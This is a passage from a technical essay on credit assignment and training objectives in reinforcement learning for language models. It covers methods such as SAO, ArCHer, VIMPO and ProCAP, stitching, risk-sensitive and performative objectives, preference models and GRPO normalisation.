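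An agent's record also contains text that it didn't write, such as web pages and test results. SAO skips these observation tokens when it computes TD errors. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 at the end of a command that runs tests. A 2,000-token report then shows that the tests failed, and the estimate is 0.3 when the agent starts its next action. The TD error at the end of the command is −0.2. Without the skip, SAO would compare the 0.5 with the critic's estimate at the start of the report, before the result was known.

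The next action's state still includes the report, so a lucky search result still raises the estimate that follows it. Hou and colleagues describe the skip as filtering out the environment's randomness, but Bai and colleagues point out that this randomness remains in the TD error.

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, and the other four benchmarks are mathematics problems solved with the help of Python. The GRPO runs in the table used SAO's rule for dropping tokens whose probability had changed too much since the model generated them. Figures are percentages.

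| Training | SWE-Bench Verified | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.0 | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 27.0 | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 29.8 | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

The critic contributes to these results, since replacing it with an average of recent scores on the same prompt cut accuracy to 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME. But none of these comparisons changes only the policy's lambda, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from bootstrapping. Each SAO batch also contained 128 different prompts, while each GRPO batch contained 16 prompts repeated eight times each.

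Another test compared token-level credit with treating each turn as a single action. After 400 training steps, the token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 and the better turn-level version scored 87.3%. When a critic supplies the credit, treating a turn as one action changes the points at which the critic makes its estimates, so it is more than a change of notation.

Hou and colleagues report that developers used SAO in the agentic part of training GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time. They don't report how SAO affected GLM-5.2's performance, and all the figures in the table are for the smaller Qwen model.

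Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese company JD.com, reproduced SAO without the preliminary critic training, whose data and model are not public. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with and without Python. Without Python, GRPO led their version of SAO by 11.1 percentage points after 200 steps and by 1.7 points after 500. With Python, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps, but their version of SAO led by 1.4 points at the end.

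Much of the early gap came from the untrained critic, whose predictions were at first worse than a constant guess. When Bai and colleagues started with group comparisons and switched to the critic once it was ready, the final model beat GRPO by 3.4 points on the task without Python and 2.8 points on the task with it. SAO and this variant both keep the outcome reward but change how they assign credit to tokens.

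### Methods that use temporal differences more fully

In SAO, the critic's targets involve no bootstrapping. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early method for agents that act over many turns, uses more bootstrapping. It treats each turn as one action for the critic and each token as one action for the policy.

The critic consists of two models, one for Q and one for V, with a whole message as the action. The target for Q is:

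r + γ·V(next turn)

Here r is the reward for the turn, and V comes from a slowly updated copy of the second model. V is trained to predict the average Q of messages the current policy would write. Both targets rely on learned estimates, so this is temporal-difference learning in the full sense. Policy gradient then trains the policy to choose the tokens of each message, using the critic's advantage for the whole message as the reward.

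Treating each turn as one step shortens the chain of estimates. In a simulated shop, for example, the critic counts a search query as one step, however many tokens it contains. Zhou and colleagues report that an older value-based method that worked token by token took more than 10 days to converge on one of their tasks, while simple fine-tuning on good examples took less than a day. They also report that ArCHer, which can reuse past interactions, needed about a hundredth as much interaction data as PPO.

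The aim is still to maximise total task reward, with later rewards discounted if γ is below 1. But the policy's immediate reward is the critic's estimate, so the critic's mistakes can affect training more than they do in SAO. The critic's input is the full interaction history, so bootstrapping from turn to turn doesn't force it to value each message separately.

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, get a one-step temporal-difference signal without a separate critic. Like the token-level reading of DPO, their method starts from the fact that an ideal policy's probabilities imply values. For a token a in state s, the advantage is:

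A(s, a) = β · log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] − β · KL(s)

The first term contains the same log-ratio as in DPO. KL(s) is the average of that log-ratio over all possible next tokens, so subtracting it makes the average advantage zero.

A second part of the training pushes the sum of each response's token advantages towards the grader's score for that response minus the average score of its group. If half the answers in a group of two-word answers succeed, the two advantages for LR should add up to 0.5, and those for LL to −0.5. The model's own probabilities determine how that total is divided among the tokens.

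On four mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.5% when trained with VIMPO and 37.4% with GRPO. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, the model averaged 35.9% with VIMPO and 32.2% with GRPO after 200 steps. They ran each experiment once and did not compare VIMPO with a well-tuned critic.

VIMPO alters the objective slightly. Its derivation includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model, which the GRPO runs did not have. But β was only 0.0005, so in the ideal solution a difference of 0.01 between two tokens' values would change their relative probability by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. The penalty would therefore rarely outweigh a real difference in score.

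### Credit for individual turns

Developers can also score an agent's turns without estimating future value. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training, 31 of which deal with agents or with both agents and reasoning. Some redistribute the outcome reward, and others add a new source of reward.

*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each turn using labels from another language model. The labels record whether the turn kept to the task's requirements, used the available information properly, and made progress. Progress adds 0.5 and good use of information adds 0.3, while a serious failure on either subtracts 0.6. If a turn qualifies for both positive amounts, only the larger counts. Breaking a core requirement sets the credit to −0.9, whatever else the turn achieved.

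In one ProCAP example, an agent must delete a song from every playlist. It removes the song from one playlist but overlooks another it has already seen. The turn earns 0.5 for progress and loses 0.6 for misusing information, so its credit is −0.1. ProCAP subtracts the group's average credit from this and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

This changes the objective. Suppose two attempts of equal length both succeed, with average turn credits of 0.4 and 0.2. Their outcome advantages are zero, but their centred turn credits average +0.1 and −0.1, so training favours the first attempt. A safe bonus would have to add up to the same total for every attempt, and subtracting the group average doesn't ensure that.

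ProCAP is also more short-sighted than temporal-difference learning. Each turn's credit applies only to the tokens in that turn. If a turn with a neutral label makes the next three succeed, it gets nothing from their labels and can be credited only through the outcome reward. A turn's credit can still vary with what came before, because the judge is given up to five earlier turns as context.

Zhong and colleagues compared ProCAP with GRPO and two other turn-level methods, G2PO and TRIAGE. G2PO combines attempts that reach the same observation and values that point by the discounted average of their outcomes. This redistributes observed outcomes, though the discount favours points closer to the end. TRIAGE uses a judge to assign each turn one of four roles, each with a fixed credit. Like ProCAP, it adds to what training rewards. The figures are average scores on three sets of agent tasks.

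| Model | GRPO | G2PO | TRIAGE | ProCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.3 | 40.5 | 44.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.2 | 53.7 | 59.7 | 65.1 |

ProCAP's lead shows that extra supervision can improve task performance. It tells us nothing about bootstrapping, because ProCAP has no value function.

### What closed laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic both published RLHF work in 2022 that used PPO with a trained critic. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had trained its o1 reasoning model with large-scale reinforcement learning, but did not publish the algorithm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed whether they train their current leading models with a critic or, if so, what lambda they use.

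Public evidence doesn't establish whether the leading closed models depend on bootstrapping or learn without it. A company known to grade only final outcomes could be using GRPO, a critic at lambda 1, or a method like SAO. Mistral's experiments used small Qwen models, so they don't show how the company trains its own products.

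## When the two methods lead to different behaviour

A developer's choice between bootstrapped and observed returns can affect a model's preferences only if it affects what the model learns to do. The conditions under which both methods lead to the same policy can fail in practice. A neural network only approximates the values, and the developer may care about more than the average score. The environment may also respond to the model's policy as a whole, not just to its actions.

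### Stitching together parts of different episodes

Suppose a learner has records of two train journeys. One went from home through a central station to the office and scored 0. The other went from a hotel through the same station to the beach and scored 1. Monte Carlo learning values home at 0 and the hotel at 1, the scores of the journeys that began there. One-step TD learning values the station at 0.5, the average of the two scores, and gives both starting points that same value. Q-learning, a form of TD learning that uses the value of the best next action instead of the average, values the station at 1. It therefore values home at 1 too, since the station connects home to the beach, although neither journey took that route.

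Researchers call this stitching. It works because the station has the same value however the traveller got there, so the learner can combine any journey into the station with any journey out of it. The additivity axiom uses the same exchange of pasts, which is harmless if the state contains everything relevant. But suppose the beach scored 1 only because the hotel guest had packed a swimsuit. If the state records only the traveller's location, the new value for home is wrong.

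On this account, TD learning can stitch, unlike Monte Carlo learning. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested whether that holds for neural networks in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* They built a game in which an agent moves around a grid, picking up boxes and putting them down until every box is on a target. There are no walls and the agent can always pick a box up again, so it never gets stuck. Three boxes on a 4×4 grid allow 560 arrangements, and eight boxes on a 5×5 grid allow more than a million.

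The game tests two kinds of stitching:

- **Exact stitching.** In training, all the boxes start in one quarter of the grid and the targets are in an adjacent quarter. In the test, the targets are in the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent can succeed by making two moves of the kind it has practised, with a halfway arrangement that it has seen both as a goal and as a start.
- **Generalised stitching.** In training, some boxes are already on their targets and the agent has to move only the others. In the test, it has to move all of them. No halfway arrangement links the test's start to its goal through training episodes, so the network has to generalise from similar arrangements.

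Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained TD and Monte Carlo versions of DQN and C-learning, along with CRL, which uses only Monte Carlo learning. They ran each one five times, with 500 million moves per run.

| Test | TD learning | Monte Carlo learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one box | DQN nearly perfect in training and in the test | CRL and C-learning much worse in the test than in training |
| Exact, more boxes | DQN declines, reaching 0% with four boxes | Almost no success in the test |
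| Generalised, two of three boxes moved in training | Small drop from training to test, almost none for DQN | Small drop for CRL and C-learning, low success for DQN |

The last row contradicts the simple account, since two Monte Carlo methods stitched without bootstrapping. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute the poor result for Monte Carlo DQN to weak exploration. The second row shows that bootstrapping isn't sufficient either. With several boxes, the agent sometimes carried one straight towards the diagonal quarter before moving the others. This created an arrangement that never occurred in training, and the agent failed even though it had mastered both halves of the task. The generalised test avoids this problem because every arrangement the agent can reach also occurs in training.

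They then enlarged the critic from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024. Test performance improved under both TD and Monte Carlo learning, with the largest gains for CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and the TD version of C-learning. They conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. But they varied the size only on the generalised tasks, where most methods already had a small gap. TD's clear advantage was in exact stitching, where they compared DQN with different algorithms instead of its own Monte Carlo version. The learning target may therefore not explain all of that advantage.

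A language model has no equivalent of the central station. Once two responses differ by a token, they remain different texts whatever comes next. If a critic stored a separate value for every text, and all the responses came from one policy, TD and Monte Carlo learning would converge to the same values. Suppose four responses begin with L. Three continue with R and score 1, and one continues with L and scores 0. Monte Carlo learning values L at 0.75, the average of the four scores. TD learning averages the values of LR and LL, weighted three to one, and also gets 0.75.

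Any sharing between different texts must therefore come from the network, which tends to give similar values to texts it represents in similar ways. A critic trained on final scores does this too, and the generalised test shows that such sharing can be enough for stitching. This is weak evidence that the choice of target matters less for large networks. Unlike the grid agents, which have six possible actions, language models have thousands, as well as extensive earlier training and a policy separate from the critic. Bortkiewicz and colleagues list the lack of a separate policy as one limit of their study. There appears to be no comparable experiment on a language model, so the size of any difference in language models is unknown.

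### Objectives that work step by step

Temporal-difference learning approximates dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and moves backward, finding the best action at each step. This works for the expected score because the best overall plan consists of the best choice at each point. It can fail for other goals, even with perfect value estimates.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) show in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, when episodes have a fixed length and there is no discounting, dynamic programming can optimise a goal only if the goal has two properties. First, mixing two distributions of returns with the same third distribution must not reverse their ranking. This is one of the expected-utility conditions, and dynamic programming needs it because it chooses an action separately in each state that chance might lead to. Second, adding the same amount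 to every return must not reverse the ranking, because dynamic programming's choices don't take into account the reward already earned.

An agent that wants the best chance of earning at least 10 in total lacks the second property. Given a choice between a certain 4 and an even chance of 10, it should gamble if it has earned nothing so far, but take the 4 if it has already earned 6.

Among goals that vary smoothly with the distribution of returns, only the mean and exponential utility have both properties. Exponential utility is:

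U = (1/λ) · log(average of exp(λ·G))

G is the return, and λ here measures the attitude to risk and is unrelated to bootstrapping. A negative λ means avoiding risk, a positive λ means seeking it, and a λ near 0 gives almost the ordinary mean. Because exp(λ·(c + G)) equals exp(λ·c) times exp(λ·G), a reward of c already earned multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so past rewards don't affect the ranking. Marthe and colleagues prove that the limit remains even if the learner predicts the whole distribution of returns from each state instead of the average.

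Discounting also breaks the method for exponential utility. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) explain that discounting weakens the attitude to risk by a factor of γ at every step. With γ at 0.9, it falls to 35% of its original strength after ten steps, so the best action in a given state can change over time. An older formula keeps the attitude to risk fixed, which gives a single equation that a form of Q-learning can solve. But the resulting policy may not be the best if judged by the exponential utility of whole episodes. Training on whole-episode scores could therefore lead to a different policy, although this difference doesn't arise when γ is 1, as it commonly is for language models.

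Another remedy is to tell the agent how much reward it has collected so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds this running total, called the stock, to the state and has the learner predict whole distributions of returns. The method can then optimise the average of any function of the return in finite episodes without discounting. For example, an agent that should collect exactly three apples can start with a stock of −3 and aim to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. Changing the initial stock to −2 makes the same trained agent collect two apples.

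The method can also maximise the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The designer chooses an initial stock, which acts as a threshold, and the agent minimises its average shortfall below that threshold. The designer then searches for the threshold that gives the best result. The agent keeps the threshold throughout the episode, even if later events would lead it to choose a different one.

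For a language model that gets one score at the end, the stock is always zero until the response is complete. To optimise a function of the score, a developer can apply it to each score before training, and either method can then maximise the average of the new scores. The two methods lead to different behaviour when the goal is not the average of any score given to individual responses. Examples include pass-at-k, which counts a set of k attempts as a success if any of them succeeds, and a penalty on variance.

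### A plan that looks better in advance

Suppose an agent's goal is its mean return minus 0.2 times the variance. A fair coin determines whether it gets 0 or a choice between 10 and 4.

| Plan if the choice arises | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score in advance | Score at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 | 0 or 10 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Take 4 | 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |

A step-by-step learner applies the goal in each state, so it takes 10, because no uncertainty remains once the coin has landed. A learner that compares whole plans before the coin lands takes 4, because the smaller prize lowers the variance. The plan to take 4 is dominated by the plan to take 10, because it gives the same prize if the coin lands one way and a smaller one if it lands the other.

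Adding the stock to the state doesn't help. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves that its method needs a condition called indifference to mixtures. If one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when chance picks the starting point. The mean-variance score violates this condition because it ranks taking 10 lower before the coin toss, even though taking 10 is better after one result and equal after the other.

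The conflict comes from this way of penalising risk, not from risk aversion in general. Exponential utility with λ = −0.4 penalises small risks almost exactly as this goal does. Under it, the plan to take 10 scores 1.69 and the plan to take 4 scores 1.27, so taking 10 is better both before the toss and at the choice.

Scoring complete episodes is not enough to make a model take 4 either. If a grader gives an episode that returns 10 a higher score than one that returns 4, the average score is highest when the model takes 10. To favour 4, the developer has to estimate the variance over many episodes and include it in the training signal. With m as the current mean return, making an episode with return x slightly more likely changes the goal in proportion to:

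x − 0.2·(x² − 2·m·x)

If the model takes 10 half the time, m is 3.5, and the formula gives 4.0 for a return of 10 and 6.4 for a return of 4, so training pushes the model towards 4. If the model already takes 10 every time, m is 5 and the formula gives 10.0 and 8.8, so training keeps it there. Training favours 10 when the model takes it more than five times in six, and 4 when the model takes 10 less often than that. Even with the goal defined over whole plans, the model may therefore settle on either option, depending on how it behaved when training began.

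Decision theorists distinguish two ways of handling such conflicts. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best in advance and sticks to it, so it takes 4 even though it then prefers 10. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and chooses only among plans it will carry out. It knows it will take 10, so it values the gamble at 0. Whole-plan training resembles resolute choice, and dynamic programming resembles sophisticated choice.

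The sophisticated agent avoids the dominated plan here, but it chooses one after a small change to the example. Suppose that before the toss it can pay 1 to remove the option of taking 10. Its returns would then be −1 or 3, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, for a score of 0.2. Not paying scores 0, so it pays, and ends up with −1 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 10. Neither way of choosing prevents dominated choices when a dominated plan scores higher on the goal itself. Gustafsson's reply to Schick has the same structure, in that the job applicant also makes a single payment because she foresees what she would choose later.

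### Environments that react to the policy

So far, the environment has responded only to the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where the environment also responds to the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each action. In the paper's everyday example of a self-driving car, driving carefully reduces accidents with little downside when other drivers don't know how the car will behave. Once they learn that such cars are always careful, they may start cutting in front of them, making journeys much longer.

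The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. But agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility.

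Bell and colleagues use smaller prizes, 10 and 5, and a predictor that knows the policy but not the action the agent will sample from it. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both boxes | Average reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
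| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In each row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the average reward, shown in the last column, falls as the agent takes both boxes more often, so the best policy is to always take one box.

An agent that learns a value for each action can't converge to that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent's final policy must be ratifiable if the agent explores enough, its value estimates become accurate, and its policy converges. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that policy. In this problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

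Bell and colleagues left policy gradient methods to future work, but the calculation for this problem is short. The episode has only one step, so there is nothing to bootstrap from and the reward is already a score for the whole episode. At p = 0.5, the ordinary policy gradient with respect to the log-odds of taking one box is −1.25, because one-box responses score lower. The true gradient of the average reward is +1.25. The ordinary formula omits the +2.5 that comes from a higher p filling the box more often. A method like GRPO would therefore reinforce the higher-scoring responses at every update while the average score fell from 7.5 towards 5.

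The result depends on what the predictor responds to. If it guessed the action itself with 99% accuracy, taking one box would earn 9.9 on average and taking both would earn 5.1. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process, so standard methods would learn to take one box.

Some policy-dependent problems can keep a learner from converging. In one, called Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in whichever city the agent is more likely to visit. The agent does best by choosing Damascus or Aleppo with equal probability. But a common type of learner takes the action it currently rates highest almost every time, so it never mixes the two equally and never converges. Learners that shift more gradually between actions did converge in a variant of this problem if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action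 problem in which these learners can't converge either.

Later work calls this setting performative reinforcement learning, a name introduced in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022). The paper studies repeated retraining, in which a developer finds a good policy for the current environment, deploys it, waits for the environment to change and trains again. Under certain assumptions, this converges to a stable policy, one that is best in the environment it produces. In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy is to take both boxes, because the opaque box is then empty and taking both yields 5 instead of 0.

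One of two ways to look for the best policy instead is to add the missing terms to the gradient. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds one term for how the policy changes rewards and another for how it changes the states that follow. In one example, a bank's lending decisions affect how much money people have, and so the credit scores of later applicants. In the paper's experiments, the corrected method earned significantly higher returns than methods that seek a stable policy, but it needs a model of how the environment reacts.

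*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead compares the average rewards of slightly different policies. In Newcomb's problem, a policy with p = 0.45 earns 7.25 on average and one with p = 0.55 earns 7.75, so the comparison favours taking one box. The paper proves that its method finds a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if a bonus for random behaviour is strong enough relative to the environment's reaction.

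Most language-model training doesn't have this problem, because a program that checks a mathematical answer gives the same score however likely the model was to write it. The problem could arise if users or other AI systems adapted to a model's known habits, or if developers kept retraining the reward model on its responses. Comparing responses within a group wouldn't reveal the effect, because the same policy writes all of them.

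## What preferences an outcome objective rewards

If the grader's scores don't depend on the policy, the training objective alone ranks every policy a model could follow. We can therefore study the preferences in that ranking without knowing what any trained model has learned. The simplest objective, the average score of complete responses, has the structure of expected utility. But developers often add a penalty, a learned reward model, a normalising step or a bonus for variety, and several of these additions change the ranking in ways that violate expected-utility theory.

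### Averaging the scores of whole responses

For a single prompt x, the plain objective is:

J(π) = sum over responses y of π(y | x) · R(x, y)

The objective multiplies the probability of each complete response by a fixed score and adds the results, so it is linear in those probabilities. Suppose policies A, B and C have average scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. If a coin toss decides before each response whether to use A or C, the average is 0.45. With B in place of A, it is 0.35. Mixing in C halves A's lead over B but can't reverse it, whatever C's score is. The objective therefore satisfies the independence axiom, one of Gustafsson's four conditions, with complete responses as the outcomes. It also satisfies the other three, because it gives every policy a single finite number.

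The score therefore acts as a utility function, and the gaps between scores determine how much risk the objective rewards. If a program scores 1 for passing all its tests, 0.5 for passing half and 0 for passing none, then a program certain to pass half has the same expected score as one with an even chance of passing all or none. A developer who considers a half-working program useless has to give it a lower score.

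Linearity applies only to whole responses. Within a response, R can be any function of the text, so the words can interact as strongly as they do in the two-word task. Anything that doesn't affect R doesn't affect the objective either. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that with a discount factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300. With a factor of 0.9999, the short answer would keep 97% of its value and the long one almost none.

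The objective also doesn't determine how much each part of a response is worth. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that add up a number for each token but learn only from judgements of complete responses. Many ways of dividing the total among tokens fit such judgements equally well, so a token's number may reflect formatting instead of sound reasoning. Two of these models, both built on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 25.4 and 27.8 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in a solution. A third model, trained to predict the outcome from every unfinished response, scored 39.1.

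A linear objective reaches its maximum when all the probability is on a response with the highest score. If several responses tie for that score, any division of probability among them is equally good. In practice, training can still concentrate probability on one of them, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the expected-return objective itself.

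Policy gradient training can favor one correct response over another that the objective ranks equally, because the gradient depends on how likely each response already is. Suppose a model gives two correct responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.3. If each response has its own adjustable logit, the average policy gradient for that logit is the response's probability times its score minus the mean score. With a score of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the mean is 0.7, so the gradient is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18 for the common correct response and 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03 for the rare one.

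### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The drift penalty adds a second term to the objective:

J(π) = average score − β · KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own responses of the log-ratio in DPO's formula. The best policy is that formula rearranged, which Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, write as:

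π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) shows that the best policy is unique, because the penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the response probabilities.

Suppose the reference model writes a bad response (score 0) with probability 0.9 and a good one (score 1) with probability 0.1. With β at 0.5, the bad response keeps its weight of 0.9, while the good one's weight becomes 0.1 × exp(2) ≈ 0.74. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, so the ideal policy still writes the bad response more often.

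| β | Best probability of the good response |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 |

This policy chooses at random, whereas an agent that simply maximised utility would always choose the good response. The odds depend on the reference policy as well as on the scores. The one-point difference in score multiplies the reference odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, whatever other responses are available.

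Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the same formula for a decision-maker with limited resources. The reference policy is what the agent would do without deliberating, and the penalty is the cost of changing that behaviour. As the cost falls to zero, the agent always picks the best option. As it grows without limit, the agent sticks to its habit. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

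With the penalty included, the objective violates independence over responses:

| Policy | Average score | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the bad response | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Always the good response | 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |
| The reference model | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The best policy | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Under expected utility, a mixture of two options can't be better than both, but under this objective the best policy is a mixture that scores higher than each of its components. A policy that always writes the bad response also scores higher than one that always writes the good response, because the reference model seldom writes the good one.

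Whether this is a defect depends on what counts as the outcome. If only the text counts, the ranking is not an expected-utility ranking. On Ortega and Braun's account, the objective also penalises the agent for changing its behaviour, so the agent has reason to prefer a partial change.

The value of the best policy is β · log Z(x), which is the exponential utility of the reference model's scores with a risk setting of 1/β. Marthe and colleagues found that step-by-step planning can handle this smooth alternative to the mean. The penalty therefore changes the preferences over responses, but a learner can still compute values token by token.

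Many developers now leave the penalty out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls this common practice and says it neither destabilised training nor led to over-optimisation.

### Reward models built from human comparisons

When no program can check a response, the scores usually come from a reward model trained on human comparisons. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a number r. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) states its rule for the probability that a person prefers response y to response z:

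P(y over z) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))]

If y scores above z and z above w, then y must score above w. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) states that scalar rewards impose a total ordering. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two preferences also determine the strength of the third, because the odds multiply. If people favour y over z by two to one and z over w by two to one, the model predicts that they will favour y over w by four to one.

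Gustafsson's job applicant prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. If she made each comparison equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to her choices would give all three jobs the same score. An objective built on those scores is transitive, so it cannot represent her cyclic preferences.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three responses, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social-choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle.

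They also prove that, when at least three labellers rank responses according to a standard random model, the chance of at least one cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The result depends on that random model, and a cycle among poor responses may not matter much for training. But the result means a reward model fitted to many people's rankings will often have to contradict the majority on at least one pair of responses.

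Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training without a single scale. Their preference model takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. The developer then looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred response. One of their examples has three responses and three groups of people. Each group has a firm preference about one pair and is evenly split on the other two pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the preferences are:

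| Comparison | Share preferring the first response |
|---|---|
| Second response over first | 65% |
| First response over third | 67.5% |
| Third response over second | 67.5% |

A Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs gives the first response a slightly higher score than the others. A policy that maximises this score always writes the first response, although 65% of people prefer the second. If the groups were 36%, 32% and 32%, the second response would score highest. The Nash policy writes the three responses with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 in the first population, and 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36 in the second, so a small change in the population causes a small change in behaviour.

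Munos and colleagues also note that a reward model depends on which pairs of responses the labellers compared. In the first population, a developer could make any of the three responses rank highest by leaving out one of the pairs. If the developer left out the comparison of the first and third responses, for example, the model would rank the third above the second and the second above the first.

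The Nash objective also conflicts with independence. Against its toughest opponent, the first response wins 35% of comparisons, each of the others wins 32.5%, and the mixture wins 50%, so a mixture again does better than all of its components. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a drift penalty, the solution is a mixture exactly when no response beats every other by majority vote.

The policy with the highest average score may not be the one most likely to be preferred, even when people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose the competing response scores 0. A policy that always scores 1 wins 73% of the time. A policy that scores 4 half the time and −1 otherwise has a higher average, 1.5, but wins only 63% of the time. Choosing between average score and win rate therefore affects how much risk the developer rewards, even though both come from the same comparisons.

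### Dividing by the standard deviation

For right-or-wrong tasks, the plain objective is the probability p of a correct response, averaged over prompts. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes this. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update for a prompt is:

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin √p]

The right-hand side is the gradient of a different objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this result and similar ones for other algorithms. The objective is p itself for plain REINFORCE and something close to log p for fine-tuning on the average correct response.

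Under the plain objective, a rise in success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth as much as a rise from 0.9 to 1.0. Under the arcsine objective, the first is worth 0.20 and the second 0.64. A rise from 0 to 0.1 is also worth 0.64, so GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

These figures assume a very large group. In smaller groups, the scores are more often identical, which gives no signal. With groups of eight, Davis and Recht's formula gives 0.19 for the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.25 for the rise from 0.9 to 1.0. The tilt towards extreme prompts remains but is much weaker.

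Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the size of this effect from the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems. In the idealised objective, the division raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. But with groups of eight answers, 44% of groups would be all correct or all incorrect.

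On a single right-or-wrong prompt, the arcsine doesn't change the preferences, because it rises whenever p rises. Davis and Recht point out that any increasing function of p has the same best policy in this case. If a model could answer every prompt perfectly, the choice of function wouldn't affect the best policy across prompts either. The choice matters when improving the model on one prompt makes it worse on another.

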